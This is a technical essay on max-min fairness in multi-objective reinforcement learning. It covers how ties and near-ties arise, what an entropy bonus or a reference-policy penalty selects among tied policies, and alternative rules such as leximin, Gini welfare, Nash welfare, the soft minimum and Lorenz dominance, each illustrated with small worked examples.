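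This follows from the balance condition, an instance of *complementary slackness* from linear programming. At any optimal weights, a max-min optimal policy earns exactly the max-min value, c, on every objective with a positive weight. So if all the weights are positive, every return equals c. If some are zero, the condition fixes only the returns with positive weights. In the maze, the weights (1, 0) fix the first return at 1 but do not fix the second.

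Some optimal weights are all positive exactly when the equaliser rule applies, which is when the Pareto frontier contains a point where all the returns are equal. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when policies may randomise, the Pareto optimal policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of the returns with positive weights. So if the frontier contains a point where every return is c, that point maximises the weighted sum for some positive weights. The highest weighted return with those weights is c, so the weights are optimal. Conversely, if positive weights are optimal, the max-min policy maximises the weighted sum with those weights. It is therefore Pareto optimal, and its equal returns are on the frontier.

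The optimal return vector can still be unique when the condition fails. If two actions give rewards of (1, 3) and (0, 4), the agent must always take the first to keep its minimum return at 10, and its return vector is then (10, 30). The only optimal weights are (1, 0), yet no other return vector is optimal.

The condition also does not make the policy unique. It holds in the one-state example, where both weights are 1/2, but the fair coin and the fixed schedule both attain (15, 15). Duplicate actions and unvisited states cause ties regardless of the weights. The condition guarantees only that the tied policies have the same expected returns.

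A trained agent's weights are never exactly optimal, so in practice it is more useful to know how far an objective's return can rise above the minimum. For any policy π with lowest return m, and any weights w, the weighted return exceeds m by at most L(w) − m. That excess is a weighted sum of the amounts Jₖ(π) − m, none of which is negative, so

Jₖ(π) − m ≤ (L(w) − m)/wₖ,

whenever wₖ is positive. The numerator on the right is the Nash gap. With a gap of 0.3, an objective with a weight of 0.3 can exceed the lowest return by at most 1, but one with a weight of 0.02 can exceed it by up to 15. A small positive weight therefore guarantees very little. The adversary in Byeon and colleagues' algorithm always gives every objective some weight, because of its bonus for spreading the weights, so in their method a positive weight alone is no evidence that the return vector is unique.

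### Near-ties

An exact tie requires rewards to coincide, which happens easily when they are counts of items. When rewards are measured quantities such as waiting times, near-ties are more likely than exact ties, and they cause much the same problems.

Suppose we raise the first reward of the action worth (1, 1) to 1.001. The actions are now worth (1.001, 1) and (1, 2), and the policies no longer tie. The best max-min policy takes the second action only about once in a thousand steps, which gives both objectives about 1.001 per step. Compared with always taking the second action, the second objective loses almost half of its return while the first gains less than 0.1%. If we instead lower the same reward to 0.999, the only optimal policy is to always take the second action. An error of a tenth of a percent in one reward can therefore determine whether the second objective gets about 1 or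 2 per step.

After the increase, both optimal weights are positive, so the return vector is unique, but the second weight is only about 0.001. An agent that always takes the second action has a lowest return within 0.001 per step of the max-min value. With any realistic amount of training data, we could not reliably distinguish this policy from the optimal one by their lowest returns.

### Two agents with the same score

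Suppose the north road, at the junction with the roadworks, has a return of −40 whatever the agent does (the figures here are invented). One agent gives the four roads returns of (−40, −10, −10, −10) and another gives them (−40, −39, −39, −39). Both agents have a max-min score of −40, but drivers on three of the roads wait almost four times as long under the second.

A benchmark that reports only the minimum would rate these agents as equals. In their main comparison on traffic lights, Byeon and colleagues report only the lowest average return for each method on each of three versions of the junction. In one version, each of the sixteen lanes is an objective, so the reported number is the lowest of sixteen returns. This is the right measure of how well a method solves the max-min problem, but readers cannot tell from it whether a method with a slightly better minimum leaves the other fifteen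 lanes much worse off. Park and colleagues also report the return for each road, so readers can check for such losses.

The training method may determine how well the better-off objectives do. Once the weights in the maze reach (1, 0), the agent earns nothing for items of the second type, and whether it keeps collecting them depends on what it learned earlier and how it explores. Park and colleagues' agent ended close to (1, 3), though (1, 1) would have scored equally well under the max-min rule. Their algorithm starts with equal weights, so the agent is rewarded for collecting both types at first, which may be why it kept doing so.

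In a small problem, a designer can find ties by computing the max-min value c, adding the constraint that every return is at least c to the linear program, and then finding the highest and lowest possible return on each objective. In the maze, the first return can only be 1, while the second can be anything from 1 to 3. This calculation is infeasible for large problems, but the designer can train several agents from different random starting points and compare their full return vectors. If the lowest returns agree and the others differ widely, the agents have probably learned different policies that tie or nearly tie.

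## Does an entropy bonus make the answer unique, and which answer does it select?

An agent that acts greedily for the optimal weights can miss the max-min policy, and several max-min policies may tie. Park and colleagues address the first problem by adding a small reward for acting at random. This entropy bonus also solves the second, because only one pattern of expected behaviour is then optimal. But it selects the most random of the tied policies, which can leave one objective with a much lower return than was possible without reducing the others.

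### The regularised problem

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the actions and log is the natural logarithm. The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, 0.69 if it tosses a fair coin between two, and 1.10 if it chooses evenly among three.

With the bonus, the problem becomes

max over d of [ min over k of Σ d(s,a)·rₖ(s,a) + α·Σ d(s)·H(π(·|s)) ],

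subject to the same flow constraints as before. The first term is the lowest return. The second adds up the entropy of the agent's choices, counting each state by d(s), the discounted expected number of visits to it. The positive number α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth. It is therefore in the same units as the rewards, and a designer who multiplies every reward by ten has to multiply α by ten to keep the same solution.

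Park and colleagues give three reasons for choosing entropy: it keeps the problem convex, makes the agent explore during training, and is simpler than the alternative discussed below. These are good engineering reasons, but none is a reason to think that the more random of two policies serves the objectives better.

### From the weights to the policy

As before, an adversary picks weights and the agent responds. Fix the weights, and let Q(s,a) be the weighted value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later bonuses included. In state s, the agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

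Σ p(a)·Q(s,a) − α·Σ p(a)·log p(a).

If the agent moves a little probability from one action to another, this sum changes in proportion to the difference between the two actions' values of Q(s,a) − α·log p(a). At the best mix no such move helps, so Q(s,a) − α·log p(a) is the same number for every action. Call it v(s). Solving for p(a) gives the policy,

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − v(s))/α ),

which is called a *softmax*. The probabilities must add up to one, and this fixes v(s):

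v(s) = α·log Σ exp( Q(s,a)/α ), where Q(s,a) = Σ wₖ·rₖ(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·v(s′).

This is the *soft Bellman equation*. It replaces the maximum of Q(s,a) over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth approximation, which exceeds that maximum by at most α·log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

The entropy bonus removes the recovery failure because it gives the agent exactly one best response to any weights. In the one-state example, a₁, a₂ and every mixture of them were equally good responses to equal weights until the bonus was added. The softmax formula now gives each action a definite probability. Since the max-min policy has to be a best response to the optimal weights, it is the softmax policy for those weights.

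This also works when the right mixture is uneven, although softmax gives equal probabilities to actions of equal value. If we double the first reward in the example, the agent should play a₁ a third of the time, and the optimal weight on the first objective, without a bonus, is 1/3. With α = 0.1, the optimal weight falls to about 0.326. This makes a₁ worth slightly less than a₂, by just enough for the softmax policy to play it a third of the time. Both returns are then just below 20.

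The proportions of the mixture thus depend on a small displacement of the weights, which shrinks as α decreases. If the weight is too high by 0.001, the probability of a₁ rises from 0.33 to 0.35 when α is 0.1. When α is 0.001, the same error raises it above 0.999, so the recovery failure returns in practice.

### Why L(w) becomes smooth

Without the bonus, the slope of L(w) in the one-state example jumps from −30 to +30 at w = 1/2. With the bonus, the agent shifts its probabilities gradually as the weights change, so the slope changes gradually too. For α = 0.1, the slope is −8.7 at w = 0.49, 0 at w = 0.50 and +8.7 at w = 0.51.

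Park and colleagues prove that the regularised L is continuously differentiable in every finite problem. Its slope with respect to wₖ is the softmax policy's return on objective k, and Park and colleagues (2026) base their weight updates on this fact. At the lowest point of L, small changes to the weights no longer help the adversary, so all objectives with a positive weight must have the same return, and no other objective can have a lower one. The softmax policy therefore automatically meets the balance condition that a greedy policy could fail.

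### What the bonus costs

The one-state example has an exact solution. The optimal weights are still one half each, by symmetry. The agent plays a₁ and a₂ with probability

1/(2 + exp(−1/(2α)))

each, and a₃ the rest of the time. The table gives the results for γ = 0.9, where the best possible minimum is 15.

| α | Probability of a₁ (same for a₂) | Probability of a₃ | Return on each objective | Loss | Guaranteed limit on the loss |
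|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 14.98 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 14.22 | 0.78 | 5.49 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.233 | 13.84 | 1.16 | 10.99 |

The agent loses return because softmax gives every action some probability, including a₃, which the best mixture never uses. As α shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the fair coin.

The last column comes from a general bound. Park and colleagues (2026), who write β for α, prove that the lowest return of the regularised policy falls short of the max-min value by at most

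β·log|A|/(1 − γ).

The proof compares the regularised policy with a true max-min policy. The regularised policy has the highest total of lowest return and bonus, so it must gain at least as much in bonus as it loses in lowest return. No policy's bonus can exceed β·log|A|/(1 − γ), because entropy is at most log|A| in any state and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). With β = 0.1, three actions and γ = 0.9, this limits the loss to about 1.1, against a value of 15. The actual loss is about 65 times smaller, because the fair coin is already quite random and leaves little bonus to gain.

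With the entropy bonus, the lowest point of L is no longer the max-min value. For α = 0.1, the lowest point is 15.70, but no policy can give its worst-off objective a return that high, because 0.71 of that value is the bonus. A designer who wants to know how well the worst-off objective does has to measure the policy's returns separately.

A smaller α does not always give a better result in practice. Park and colleagues (2026) tested five values on small random problems with γ = 0.8, which they also solved exactly by linear programming. The error in the optimal value fell from 0.061 at β = 0.1 to 0.004 at β = 0.03, but rose to 0.021 at β = 0.001. They suggest that 3,000 rounds of training were not enough for small β because the weights converge more slowly. This fits the doubled-reward example, where the weights must be almost exact when α is small.

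### Why only one occupancy measure is optimal

Park and colleagues show that the total entropy bonus is a concave function of the occupancy measure. This makes the problem convex, but proving that the solution is unique takes a further argument, because a concave function can reach its maximum at more than one point.

Suppose two occupancy measures are both optimal. Their average also satisfies the flow constraints, and its lowest return is at least the average of their lowest returns. Its entropy bonus is also at least the average of their bonuses, and is strictly higher if the two policies' action probabilities differ in any state that both visit. The average would then have a higher objective value than either measure, which contradicts their optimality. The two policies must therefore have the same action probabilities in every state that both visit.

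Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so they choose actions with the same probabilities on the first step and reach each next state with the same probability. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so their occupancy measures are equal.

For reinforcement learning with a single reward, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, likewise explain that entropy adds curvature and makes the optimal policy unique, and they give a bound of the same form on the loss. They also warn that the regularised return is generally not concave in the policy's action probabilities unless α is unreasonably large. The argument above therefore averages occupancy measures rather than policies.

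The result also determines what the agent does in states that a max-min policy could avoid. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the agent has some chance of visiting every reachable state. That may be unwelcome if some are dangerous.

### Which of the tied policies is left?

In the tie between actions worth (1, 1) and (1, 2), the lowest return is always 10, so the entropy bonus is the only part of the objective the agent can change. The bonus is largest when the agent chooses evenly between the two actions, which gives expected returns of (10, 15). Always choosing the second action would give (10, 20), which Pareto-dominates (10, 15).

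Reducing α does not help. The even mix is optimal whether α is 1 or 0.000001, because no other policy has a higher lowest return to offset its smaller bonus. The bound on the loss does not rule out the even mix either, because it limits only the fall in the lowest return, which here is zero.

In general, as α shrinks to zero, the agent approaches the tied policy with the most discounted entropy. For every α, the regularised policy's lowest return is no higher than that of any max-min optimal policy, but its total including the bonus is at least as high, so its entropy must be at least as high. The loss in the lowest return vanishes as α does.

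The table applies this rule to several ties, with γ = 0.9. In these cases the selected policy is the same for every α.

| Actions | Policy that the bonus selects | Expected returns | Is it Pareto-dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 2) | Half each | (10, 15) | Yes, by (10, 20) |
| (1, 1), (1, 1000) | Half each | (10, 5005) | Yes, by (10, 10000) |
| (1, 1), a second copy of (1, 1), (1, 2) | A third each | (10, 13.3) | Yes, by (10, 20) |
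| (1, 3, 2), (1, 2, 3) | Half each | (10, 25, 25) | No |
| (1, 3, 2), a second copy of (1, 3, 2), (1, 2, 3) | A third each | (10, 26.7, 23.3) | No |

The third and fifth rows are perhaps the strangest, because listing the same action twice changes what each objective gets without changing what the agent can achieve. The even split in the fourth row is fair only because the designer happened to list one action for each side.

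At the junction where roadworks block the north road, the north road's return is −40 whatever the lights do. If the other roads' returns can never fall below −40, the entropy bonus makes the controller pick each of the four light phases a quarter of the time, regardless of where the cars are. This answer is unique because the bonus rewards randomness, which none of the drivers wants.

This harm occurs only when the tied policies have different return vectors. Where the equaliser rule applies, every max-min policy has the same expected returns, so for a small α the choice among them has almost no effect on any objective's expected return, though it can still affect individual runs. In the one-state example, the schedule that always helps whichever objective is behind returns exactly (15, 15) in every run, but it earns no bonus because it is not random. The agent instead comes close to tossing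 a fair coin at every step, and a fair coin's expected minimum is only about 12.2.

Park and colleagues write that their regularised formulation "produces the max-min policy without ambiguity". That is a fair description of the one-state example, up to a small error. But when policies tie, there is no single max-min policy, and the bonus determines a choice that the max-min rule leaves open. The bonus also doesn't explain why their agent did well on both objectives in the four-room maze, since it gives the agent no reason to collect the last item of the second type.

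### Are the weights unique too?

The weights may not be unique even when the policy is. With an entropy bonus, the adversary can still divide a weight in any way between two objectives with identical rewards.

Park and colleagues (2026) give a condition that rules this out. Each action in a state has a vector of the returns on all K objectives that follow from taking it. If, in at least one state the agent visits, these vectors minus the policy's average vector for that state span all K dimensions, then L is strictly convex and has a single lowest point. This is because the curvature of L is the covariance of the return vectors in each state, summed over states in proportion to how often the agent visits them and divided by α, so L curves in every direction in which the actions' returns differ.

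The exceptions include ordinary problems, although the paper describes them as degenerate. The vectors average to zero under the policy, so with |A| actions they span at most |A| − 1 dimensions. A junction with four roads and four light phases therefore fails the condition. The paper's traffic experiment, with sixteen lanes and four phases, fails it too. The paper provides a separate, weaker convergence result for such cases.

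The weights can be unique even when the condition fails. In the lottery between states A and B, each state has two actions, so neither state meets the condition for two objectives. Without an entropy bonus, any weight from 1/4 to 3/4 is optimal. With the bonus, the two states together make L curve in both directions, and only equal weights are optimal.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Instead of rewarding randomness, a designer can penalise the agent for departing from a *reference policy*. Park and colleagues consider this version in an appendix. It replaces the entropy in each state with minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities are from the reference's. The softmax formula then multiplies each action's factor by its probability under the reference:

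π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)·exp( Q(s,a)/α ).

The entropy bonus is the special case where the reference policy gives every action equal probability. Park and colleagues prefer it because the agent then doesn't need to learn or store a reference policy.

The uniqueness argument still holds if the reference policy gives every action some probability, but the selected policy is different. In the tie between (1, 1) and (1, 2), the agent copies the reference. The expected returns are (10, 19) if the reference takes the second action 90% of the time, and (10, 11) if it does so 10% of the time. A good reference can therefore avoid most of the waste, but not all of it if it gives the worse action some probability.

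A poor reference can also lower the minimum. Suppose the reference in the one-state example plays a₃ 98% of the time and the other two actions 1% each. With α = 0.1, the agent still plays a₃ about a quarter of the time, and both returns fall to 13.8, compared with 14.98 under the entropy bonus.

Language model developers routinely use this kind of penalty, with the model before reinforcement learning as the reference. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, points out that the penalty breaks ties in favour of the policy closest to the original model, including in its stylistic habits. That seems more defensible than favouring randomness, since somebody at least chose the original model, but the objectives still don't affect which of the tied policies is selected.

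### Small changes in the rewards

The bonus also affects how stable the selected policy is. Xu studies how an optimal policy responds to small changes in the rewards, such as those caused by retraining a reward model or correcting an error in it. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), but there is no similar guarantee for the optimal policy.

To prove this, Xu starts with a state where a₁ and a₂ are tied for best and the agent takes a₁. Xu then raises the value of a₂ by a tiny amount ε and uses the Bellman equation to find rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the old ones by at most ε(1 + γ), but a₂ is now the only optimal action in that state, so the agent has to switch to it completely. The policy still jumps if the agent spreads its probability evenly over m tied actions, because the probability of a₂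 then goes from 1/m to 1.

Designers can exploit such jumps. If a language model earns the same reward for a correct answer in free text and in a structured format, a small extra reward for the format makes the structured answer strictly better. But a small accidental change to the reward can cause an unwanted jump in the same way.

With an entropy bonus, the policy changes gradually. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than δ, the total probability that moves from some actions to others in any state is at most

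δ/(2α(1 − γ)).

For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a change of 0.002 can move at most 0.1 of the probability. A smaller α weakens this guarantee, and for α = 0.001 the limit is 10, which rules nothing out because the total probability is only 1.

The near-tie between actions worth about (1, 1) and (1, 2) shows a benefit and a drawback of the bonus. Without it, raising the first action's first reward from 0.999 to 1.001 moves the agent from always taking the second action to almost never taking it. With α = 0.1, the same change only lowers the probability of the second action from 0.5025 to 0.4975. But the second objective now gets about 1.5 per step in both cases, when it could have had 2 with almost no loss to the first. With α = 0.0001, the probability again drops sharply, from 0.99995 to 0.001.

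Xu considers agents with several rewards but assumes that the weights stay fixed when the rewards change, and says that a fuller analysis would be needed if they did not. Max-min weights do change with the rewards. The regularised max-min policy still changes continuously, because it is the only maximiser of a quantity that varies continuously with the rewards, but it can change faster than Xu's limit for fixed weights allows. Suppose two actions are worth (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the designer adds 0.00005 to the first objective's reward for both actions, the optimal weights move from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), and the probability of the first action falls by 0.0025, which is ten times the limit. With fixed weights, the same change would not affect the policy.

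## Which other rules break ties, and what does each select?

An entropy bonus breaks ties in favour of more random policies, whereas the rules in this section use the returns. Leximin maximises the lowest return, then the second-lowest, then the third, and so on, so it never lowers the minimum. Most of the other rules allow a lower minimum if the remaining objectives gain enough.

### Leximin

Leximin sorts each policy's returns from lowest to highest, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ u_K, and compares two policies by u₁, then by u₂ if their u₁ values are equal, and so on. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) gives the example of (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). The third vector ranks last because its lowest entry is 1, while the other two have a lowest entry of 2. Of those two, (5, 2, 4) ranks higher because its second-lowest entry is 4 rather than 3.

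A leximin-best vector is max-min optimal, since leximin compares the minimums first. It is also Pareto optimal, because raising one return without lowering another raises some entry of the sorted list and lowers none. In the tie between actions worth (1, 1) and (1, 2), leximin therefore selects (10, 20). Like max-min, leximin still depends on units and zero points, so a designer has to decide what to compare. *Maximin Relative Improvement* notes that leximin can be applied to raw utilities or to relative improvements, depending on the intended idea of fairness.

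*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) points out that no scalarisation can reproduce the leximin ranking of all vectors. For every real number c, such a scalarisation would have to score (c, c + 1) above (c, c), and both below (b, b) for any b greater than c. The intervals between the scores of (c, c) and (c, c + 1) would therefore never overlap for different values of c. Each interval would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

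### Why leximin selects a single return vector

A convex achievable region has at most one leximin-best vector. Abernethy and colleagues prove this with a midpoint argument.

Suppose two different vectors, x and y, are both leximin-best. Their sorted lists must be identical, so they contain the same numbers in different places. Let m be the lowest number whose places differ between x and y. Every number below m belongs to the same objectives in both vectors, so the midpoint (x + y)/2 has those numbers too. On all the other objectives, x and y are both at least m, so the midpoint equals m only where both of them do. Since x and y have equally many entries of m but not on the same objectives, the midpoint has fewer, and its remaining entries are all above m. The midpoint therefore ranks above x and y under leximin, which contradicts the assumption that they were best.

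For example, the actions (1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3) give the vectors (10, 30, 20) and (10, 20, 30), which have the same sorted list. Their midpoint, (10, 25, 25), beats both. If the designer forbids randomising, the agent may be unable to reach the midpoint, and the two vectors tie again.

### A series of linear programs

When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, a designer can find the leximin solution by solving the max-min linear program repeatedly:

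1. Maximise c, subject to every return being at least c.
2. Find the objectives that cannot rise above this c while all the others stay at c or higher. Fix their returns at c.
3. Maximise the lowest return among the remaining objectives, while keeping the fixed returns where they are. Go back to step 2, and stop when every return is fixed.

For the actions with rewards (1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3), the first program gives c = 10, and only the first objective is stuck at that value. The next program raises the lower of the other two returns to 25, where both are stuck.

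Step 2 can require a lot of computation because it tests each remaining objective with a separate linear program. For the junction with sixteen lanes, the whole procedure could need about 150 programs. Using the dual weights reduces this to at most sixteen. By the balance condition, any objective with a positive optimal weight must be stuck at c. At least one weight is positive, so each round fixes at least one return without further tests. An agent that learns from experience has no such programs to solve, and would have to learn a new policy at every stage, under more constraints each time.

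Step 2 also relies on exact answers from the solver. Hartman and colleagues consider two objectives that share a total of 1, so the best minimum is 0.5. If the solver returns 0.49, each objective can still reach 0.51 while the other stays at 0.49. Neither appears to have reached its limit, so the procedure may never end.

They therefore adapt a different method, by Ogryczak and Śliwiński, which works with sums. The second-lowest return is awkward to maximise because it is not concave: it is 30 for both (30, 0) and (0, 30), but 15 for their midpoint. The sum of the t lowest returns is concave. Stage t pushes that sum as high as possible while keeping the shorter sums at the levels already reached. Writing a constraint for every group of t objectives would take 12,870 constraints for groups of eight lanes out of sixteen, so the method uses the identity

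u₁ + … + u_t = max over y of [ t·y − Σ max(0, y − Jₖ) ],

which needs only one extra variable for y and one for each objective. For returns of (10, 14, 30) and t = 2, the best y is 14, and the formula gives 28 − 4 = 24.

### Small errors and small gains

An error at one stage can have a large effect at a later one. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, show this with predictors that serve three groups of people, where a lower error is better. One predictor has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Another has errors of 0.5 + 2α, 0 and 0.5, where α is tiny. Leximin selects the first predictor. But if the designer overestimates the best possible worst-case error by α, an even mix of the two becomes acceptable, with errors of 0.5 + α, 0.25 and 0.25. The next stage prefers this mix because it halves the second group's error, and the third group's error rises from 0 to 0.25.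 (Many people would think the mistake had made the result fairer.)

Abernethy and colleagues prove that if the region is a polytope, the final error shrinks to zero as the solver becomes more precise. This result covers every problem with finitely many states and actions, though the precision required differs from problem to problem. With infinitely many actions, the region can have curved sides. Abernethy and colleagues construct a curved convex region where the highest of three returns should be 1, but the procedure can leave it at 3/4 however precise the solver is.

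Even when solved exactly, leximin can greatly reduce one objective for a tiny gain in another. In another example from Abernethy and colleagues, the agent can reach any point between (ε, ε, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3). For any positive ε, leximin selects (ε, ε, 1), which raises the first objective by ε but, when ε is small, lowers the second by almost 2/3. This behavior comes from max-min, and leximin does not help in the near-tie between (1.001, 1) and (1, 2) because it breaks only exact ties.

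### What should count as approximately leximin?

Exact solutions often can't be found, so researchers have tried to define approximate ones, but the obvious definitions fail. Suppose the leximin-best vector is (1, 2, 3) and the designer tolerates an error of 10%. Hartman and colleagues first consider accepting any vector whose sorted entries are at least 90% of these. That would accept (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) even if (0.9, 1000, 1000) were achievable. A stricter definition would require each entry to be within 10% of the best possible value, given that the lower entries may also fall short by 10%. It would then reject (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), but also the exact solution, because its second entry is 2 when 1000 is possible.

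Hartman and colleagues' own definition avoids both problems. For a 10% error, it rejects a vector x only if, for some k, another achievable vector is at least as high as x at every position before the k-th in the sorted list and more than 1/0.9 times as high at the k-th. If every stage of the sum-based method is solved to within 10%, the result meets this definition with a factor of about 0.89 instead of 0.9, regardless of the number of objectives. This guarantee seems to conflict with the curved region, but Abernethy and colleagues explain that the two papers measure closeness differently. Hartman and colleagues' definition can accept a vector with a much lower third-lowest return if its second-lowest is slightly higher.

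*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) uses a simpler definition, under which a vector must be at least as good in the leximin order as every achievable vector multiplied by a factor such as 0.9. This guarantees little beyond the minimum. If (1, 1000, 1000) is achievable, the scaled vector is (0.9, 900, 900), and (0.91, 0.91, 0.91) ranks above it because its lowest entry is higher.

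### Adding a little of the sum

A cheaper way to avoid waste is to maximise

min over k of Jₖ(π) + ε·[ J₁(π) + … + J_K(π) ]

for a small positive ε. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, call an equivalent rule "regularized maxmin". The score rises whenever any return rises, so every optimal policy is Pareto optimal, and a single linear program finds one. In the game against the adversary, the rule adds ε to every objective's weight. In the four-room maze, the agent would then keep earning a small reward for items of the second type, even after the adversary had moved all its own weight to the first.

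If ε is small enough, the rule only breaks ties. The linear program always has an optimal corner, and it has finitely many corners, so below some threshold no gain in the sum can make up for a lower minimum. The threshold depends on the problem. It is 1/2 for actions worth (2, 2) and (1, 5), but about 0.001 for actions worth (1.001, 1) and (1, 2). In the latter case, an agent with ε = 0.01 always takes the second action. This lowers the minimum by a tenth of a percent and doubles the second return, which most designers would probably welcome.

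The sum gives equal weight to the second-lowest return and the highest. If two actions are worth (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 4), it selects returns of (10, 10, 40), while leximin selects (10, 20, 20). Diana and colleagues object on similar grounds to earlier work that broke ties between predictors by overall accuracy. They ask why a designer who aimed to help the disadvantaged should abandon that aim after settling the error of only one group. The sum can also leave a tie unbroken. If the actions are worth (1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3), the sum is always 60.

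### Weighting the sorted returns

The *generalised Gini welfare* gives a separate weight to each place in the sorted list:

G(π) = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + w_K·u_K, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_K > 0.

The largest weight always goes to whichever objective has the lowest return. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer choose this function because it meets their three requirements for a fair rule: it favours Pareto improvements, treats all objectives alike, and rises when return shifts from a better-off objective to a worse-off one, as long as the worse-off one does not overtake the other.

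Any other order of the weights gives a score at least as high, so G is the lowest of K! weighted sums. This is equivalent to letting an adversary choose the order of a fixed list of weights. The rule is close to max-min when the weights are very unequal and close to the plain sum when they are nearly equal. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the rule approaches leximin. With two objectives, it is the same as the minimum plus ε times the sum, where ε = w₂/(w₁ − w₂). Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an ε of 2, which protects the worse-off objective less than the weights might suggest. With actions worth (2, 2) and (1, 5), they select (10, 50), which halves the minimum.

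*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser definition that allows weights to be equal or zero. Weights of (1, 0, …, 0) give exactly the max-min rule, including its ties. Strictly decreasing weights remove wasteful ties but don't always select a single return vector. For instance, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, actions with returns (2, 2) and (0, 5) both score 2, as does any mixture of them.

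The Gini rule is also time-inconsistent, like max-min. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer show that, under a mild condition on how the states connect, this problem disappears if the designer scores the long-run average reward instead of the discounted return.

### Multiplying the returns

*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the returns,

N(π) = ( J₁(π) × J₂(π) × … × J_K(π) )^(1/K).

Maximising the product of the returns is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, so gains and losses are compared as percentages. A 1% loss on one objective is worth accepting for a gain of slightly more than 1% on another. With actions worth (2, 2) and (1, 5), choosing the second action two thirds of the time is optimal and gives returns of (13.3, 40). The sum of logarithms is strictly concave, so only one return vector is optimal, as long as some policy gives every objective a positive return.

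Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) stress in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the units do not matter. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies every policy's product by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the one-state example, the agent still plays a₁ half the time after such a change, whereas max-min would cut that share to 1/11. Adding a constant to a reward, however, can change the ranking. Adding 3 to the first reward at every step makes it best to always play a₂, just as it does under max-min. At the traffic junction, the rule doesn't work unless the returns are shifted, because all four are negative and their product grows as the waiting gets worse.

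Fan and colleagues compute Nash welfare for each run and then average it, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that only the welfare of the expected returns can guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is not linear. Nonlinearity explains why the two measures differ, but the choice between them, as with the expected minimum, depends on whether average results or single runs matter. Averaging last makes the best policy harder to find. Fan and colleagues prove that, on standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even in a deterministic environment. Such an algorithm could be used to solve a division problem already known to be hard, by having an agent hand out indivisible items one at a time.

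*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes four axioms for a fair objective and proves that only Nash welfare satisfies all of them. The Gini rule does not, though it meets the criteria set by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, so which rule counts as fair depends on the axioms chosen. The 2022 paper also shows that Nash welfare can be hard to learn because, when the environment is unknown, a lower bound on the agent's regret grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders.

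### Softening the minimum

The *soft minimum* replaces the lowest return with

−(1/c)·log[ exp(−c·J₁(π)) + … + exp(−c·J_K(π)) ],

where a larger c brings the score closer to the true minimum. The lowest return dominates the sum inside the brackets, but the others still count a little. For any c, the score rises with every return, and only one return vector is optimal in a convex region. That vector's minimum is at most (log K)/c below the max-min value.

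Giving the adversary a bonus of 1/c for each unit of entropy in its weights produces the same score. The entropy bonus in the previous section instead rewards randomness in the agent's actions, so the two bonuses can favor different policies. In the tie between (1, 1) and (1, 2), the soft minimum alone selects (10, 20). But with c = 1, the second objective has so little weight that adding an entropy bonus of α = 0.1 for the agent almost cancels this preference, and the agent takes the second action only about 51% of the time.

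Abernethy and colleagues prove that as c grows, the soft minimum's choice approaches the leximin solution in any polytope. The two lowest returns converge quickly, falling short of their leximin values by roughly (log K)/c, but the third-lowest and higher returns can require an arbitrarily large c. For example, between (ε, ε, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3), the soft minimum's choice stays close to the second point until c is large enough for a difference of ε to matter.

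They also show how to reach the soft minimum's choice by averaging, which suits reinforcement learning because each round is an ordinary single-reward problem. In each round, the algorithm sets each objective's weight in proportion to exp(−c × that objective's average return so far), then finds a greedy policy for those weights. The average return vector approaches the soft minimum's optimum, with an error in the score of order c·(log T)/T after T rounds. The usual version of this method instead sets the weights from the total of past returns with a constant step size, and can fail to approach leximin however long it runs.

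### Keeping a set of fair policies

*Lorenz dominance* rejects unfair return vectors without choosing a single winner. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, replace each return vector by its running totals,

L = (u₁, u₁ + u₂, …, u₁ + … + u_K),

and discard a vector if another one's list of totals Pareto-dominates its own. The vector (8, 0) has totals of (0, 8), so it loses to (5, 3), whose totals are (3, 8). The vectors that survive form the Lorenz front. With actions worth (2, 2) and (1, 5), everything from (20, 20) to (10, 50) survives, because a lower minimum comes with a higher total, and someone has to choose.

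The Lorenz front always contains the leximin solution. It also contains every solution the Gini rule can select, because a Gini score is a weighted sum of the running totals with positive weights. The minimum plus ε times the sum depends only on the first and last totals, so it scores (10, 20, 30) and (10, 25, 25) equally and can select the first, even though the second Lorenz-dominates it.

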